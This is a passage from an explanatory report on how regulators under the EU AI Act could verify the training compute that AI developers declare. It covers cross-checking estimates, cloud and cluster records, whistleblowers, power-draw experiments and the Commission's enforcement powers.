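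Developers would have another reason to shape what they disclose if regulators tied the threshold to the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues discuss setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest known run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. A developer with an unannounced run of 2 × 10²⁷ could raise the threshold to 2 × 10²⁶ by disclosing it, which would free its own smaller models from the extra duties. By staying silent, it would keep more of its rivals' models above the threshold. It could influence the rule either way without reporting a false number. Erben and colleagues prefer to have an expert body adjust the threshold continuously, but they acknowledge that developers could also time their disclosures to influence that body.

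### Checking a run that the developer has declared

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. A verifier has to check that the developer described its declared computing accurately and that it left nothing out. The second check is needed because even a perfect audit of one training run can't show that there were no others.

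For a declared training run, regulators can compare the hardware and parameter estimates that Erben and colleagues want developers to report. They could add a third estimate based on electricity use, because the AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that understated its total compute would have to keep several numbers consistent, including the chip-hours, training dates, token count and electricity use. Some of these also appear in other companies' records, such as a power supplier's bills.

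Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the estimates as evidence of a breach. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its electricity records imply 12.6 million hours on H100 chips. Two explanations fit:

12.6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.2 ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

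12.6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A utilisation of 20% is poor but within the range that Erben and colleagues consider normal. The regulator can't tell from electricity use alone whether a run was inefficient and below the threshold or ordinary and well above it. It can ask for utilisation logs, but the developer produces those too. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates won't reliably detect fraud. For direct proof, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

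Cloud companies could supply evidence that the AI developer doesn't control. Many developers rent their chips, and the cloud company already records how many each customer uses and for how long, for billing. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 60 days could perform only about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP even at peak speed, so it can't have exceeded the European threshold on those chips. With 10,000 H100s, the maximum is about 5 × 10²⁵, and a utilisation of 20% to 60% gives between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵. The customer could have trained a model above the threshold, but it might instead have used the chips to answer users' questions. Data on network traffic and chip activity would help to distinguish the two.

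Cloud records are less useful when the AI developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and no cloud company sees what a customer does elsewhere. Erben and colleagues also say that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and that the AI Act doesn't clearly give regulators access to cloud data. They suggest a voluntary check in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm the figure.

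A regulator can also roughly estimate a model's training compute from its test results, because researchers have measured how prediction errors fall as developers add compute. Erben and colleagues would investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This check requires no confidential records and could work for undeclared models too. It could also cast doubt on a claim of an enormous training run if the model performed no better than models with much smaller runs.

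A model that performs surprisingly well for its reported compute may have been trained with a better method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the gain from better methods at a little under threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a year-old model with about 2.7 times less compute, which is more than the twofold difference between honest estimates. Distillation and good training data can widen the gap further. A suspicious test score is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it can't by itself establish how much compute was used.

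### Showing that no run is missing

A regulator looking for undeclared runs first has to know who could have carried one out. Cloud companies could help by identifying every customer that rents more than a set amount of computing, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. The records might cover who owns the customer and what it wants the chips for. A 2023 American executive order, no longer in force, called for a basic version of this, under which cloud companies would have had to report foreign customers who used their services to train highly capable models.

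Such a scheme doesn't cover companies with their own chips, so Erben and colleagues also suggest a register of large computing clusters. Regulators could build one from company announcements, compulsory reports and chip makers' sales records, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for sites missing from it.

The level at which a cluster has to be reported matters a great deal. The same American order set it at a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s in the 16-bit format. At a utilisation of 40%, a cluster that size would reach the European threshold in about three days:

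10²⁵ / (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds

The 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B had a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a sixth of the American reporting level, but training the model took about four times the compute of the European threshold. A European register would therefore have to include more clusters, including some much smaller than the American level.

Even a complete register of chips would show only who had enough to train a large model. A company can run 20,000 chips all year to serve its customers without training anything. Regulators would have to compare each cluster's capacity with its declared uses and ask about any capacity those uses don't account for.

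A large training run involves engineers, managers and often the staff of a cloud company, any of whom might notice that an official total leaves something out. The European Union's directive on whistleblowers already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to set up now, but they can't say how effective these would be. That depends largely on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their employer. Whistleblowing is one of the few methods that could expose both undeclared computing and a false total for a declared run.

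### Can outsiders estimate the operations themselves?

In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tested whether someone who couldn't see a developer's code could still estimate the FLOP in a training run. The researcher trained language models on random tokens in 88 configurations, ten times each, using two Nvidia V100 chips joined by a fast link. A software tool counted the operations to provide the true totals. The estimator received only the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between them.

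The simplest version used power alone:

operations = (energy above idle − overhead power × time) / energy per operation

The researcher gave the estimator the true totals for two-thirds of the configurations, used those configurations to calculate the energy per operation and the overhead, and tested the estimator on the remaining third. The researcher repeated this 200 times with different random splits.

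| Estimator | Median error on honest runs |
|---|---|
| Linear formula with power, memory activity and link traffic | 15.1% |
| Linear formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.4% |

Leaving out two of the three signals made the linear formula more accurate. If that held in a real data centre, a verifier might need only power meters rather than equipment on the links between chips.

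The researcher then played a dishonest developer who could choose unusual training settings but couldn't interfere with the readings. The most successful approach raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single run was underestimated by 41%. With an error that large, a run that used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be estimated at 9.4 × 10²⁴, just below the European threshold. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on honest runs, but its estimates were the easiest to distort.

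The estimator's 10% error on honest runs is smaller than the typical 1.4-fold gap between the two standard methods. But Meta's run used about 8,000 times as many chips as the experiment, and newer ones. The estimator was also calibrated and tested on the same machine, and its power readings came from the chips' own sensors, which a real verifier might not trust. One person designed both the estimator and the attacks on it, and a separate team might have found stronger attacks.

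A verifier who can't calibrate on cooperative runs knows much less. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a power meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times a machine's declared capacity in the worst case. That figure fell to 0.059 times when they granted the verifier every further check and assumption they considered.

Researchers have had more success recognising the type of work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by a single H200 chip. A classifier separated training from other AI work and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on unseen models. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) also relies on measurements from an H200.

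For a whole data centre, the evidence is newer and comes from simulations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and his co-authors published some in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026). Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of simulated meter readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

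If the verifier judged each five-minute period separately, an honest operator would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. The researchers therefore combined the readings over a day, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day. Operators who tried to hide their training sometimes succeeded, but the most effective methods required much more computing to reach the same result. The method also reacts to other work with a regular rhythm, and it shows only that training probably took place. A regulator would still have to find out how many operations the run used.

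### How close are these methods to use?

Interest in verifying compute comes partly from proposals for international agreements under which rival governments would have to check each other's AI projects. Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and separate sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The researchers intend the sources to be largely independent, so that a government wouldn't have to rely on any one of them.

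They expect that determined governments could get around the technical methods until engineers solve several problems. Engineers still have to design trustworthy sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, for example, and build small computing clusters where both sides can safely repeat parts of a declared run. Repeating a sample could confirm that the declared training happened. The verifier would then compare the total declared computing with the total estimated from the sensor readings, to see whether the declarations left anything out.

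*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements and how governments might verify them. IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed to the report, says the team deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, describes the ideal as a system that proves compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Secrecy also hinders domestic regulators, because developers guard the records that would best support a compute figure. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing such secrets.

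*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls verification research "nascent", and the 2026 experiments support that description, since they used one or two chips or a simulated data centre. A regulator checking a frontier model today has to rely mainly on documents, outside records and people.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, including figures for the computing and energy used in training. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama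 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers could make reporting a false total expensive. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP of training costs about $7 million, so even a €15 million fine exceeds the computing bill for a model at the threshold. But the deterrent also depends on the chance that the Commission finds out. If that chance were 5%, the expected fine would be €750,000.

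The notification rule gives the Commission more information about developers that report reaching the compute threshold than about those that don't. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and must include supporting evidence. A developer that puts its total at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't have to send this notice, and normally shares its documentation only if the Commission asks for it.

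Some developers of open-source models don't have to keep this documentation for the authorities unless their model is classed as a systemic risk. But that classification may depend on the compute total that the documentation would support. The Commission can still ask questions about such a model, but the developer may have no documentation ready to hand over.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data. Mondaq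 doesn't mention any request about training compute.

Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies and hadn't named the companies. It added that a request doesn't imply a violation. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. That would be a good way to learn what the model can do, but it would give only indirect evidence of how many operations were used to train it.

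No regulator or developer appears to have published an independent audit of a frontier model's compute total. A useful audit would need access to the underlying records and a list of the developer's other large runs. It would also need an auditor whose income didn't depend on the developer, to avoid the mistake made in Gujarat, where firms paid their own auditors.

### Why the lack of exposed cases proves little

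Outsiders have few compute figures to examine. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, of the reasoning-model developers they considered, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. The documentation that the AI Act requires goes to regulators on request, so better enforcement won't necessarily produce more public figures.

Outsiders don't know how many models should be above the threshold. Erben and colleagues forecast the number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. With that much uncertainty, a regulator can't tell from the number of notifications whether any are missing.

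Suppose developers had understated 4 of 20 compute totals, and outsiders had a 5% chance of exposing each one. The chance that none had come to light would be

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

If four totals were false and outsiders had an independent 80% chance of exposing each one, the chance that they would expose none would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A clean record is therefore good evidence of honesty when people check carefully, but when hardly anyone can check, observers would expect a clean record whether or not developers were honest.

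Forest offset developers had a clean-looking record too, before researchers tested their claims. The researchers could test them years later because satellites had photographed the forests throughout, including areas that no project covered. The satellites' owners had no stake in the credits, and the archive existed before anyone disputed the credits. Several teams were able to use the images to build their own comparisons and recheck one another's work.

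Computing has no comparable public archive. The evidence left by a training run is mostly logs, invoices and electricity bills, which last only as long as somebody keeps them. Publishing a model preserves part of the record. Anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 405B can count its 405 billion parameters, but has to take Meta's word that it was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.
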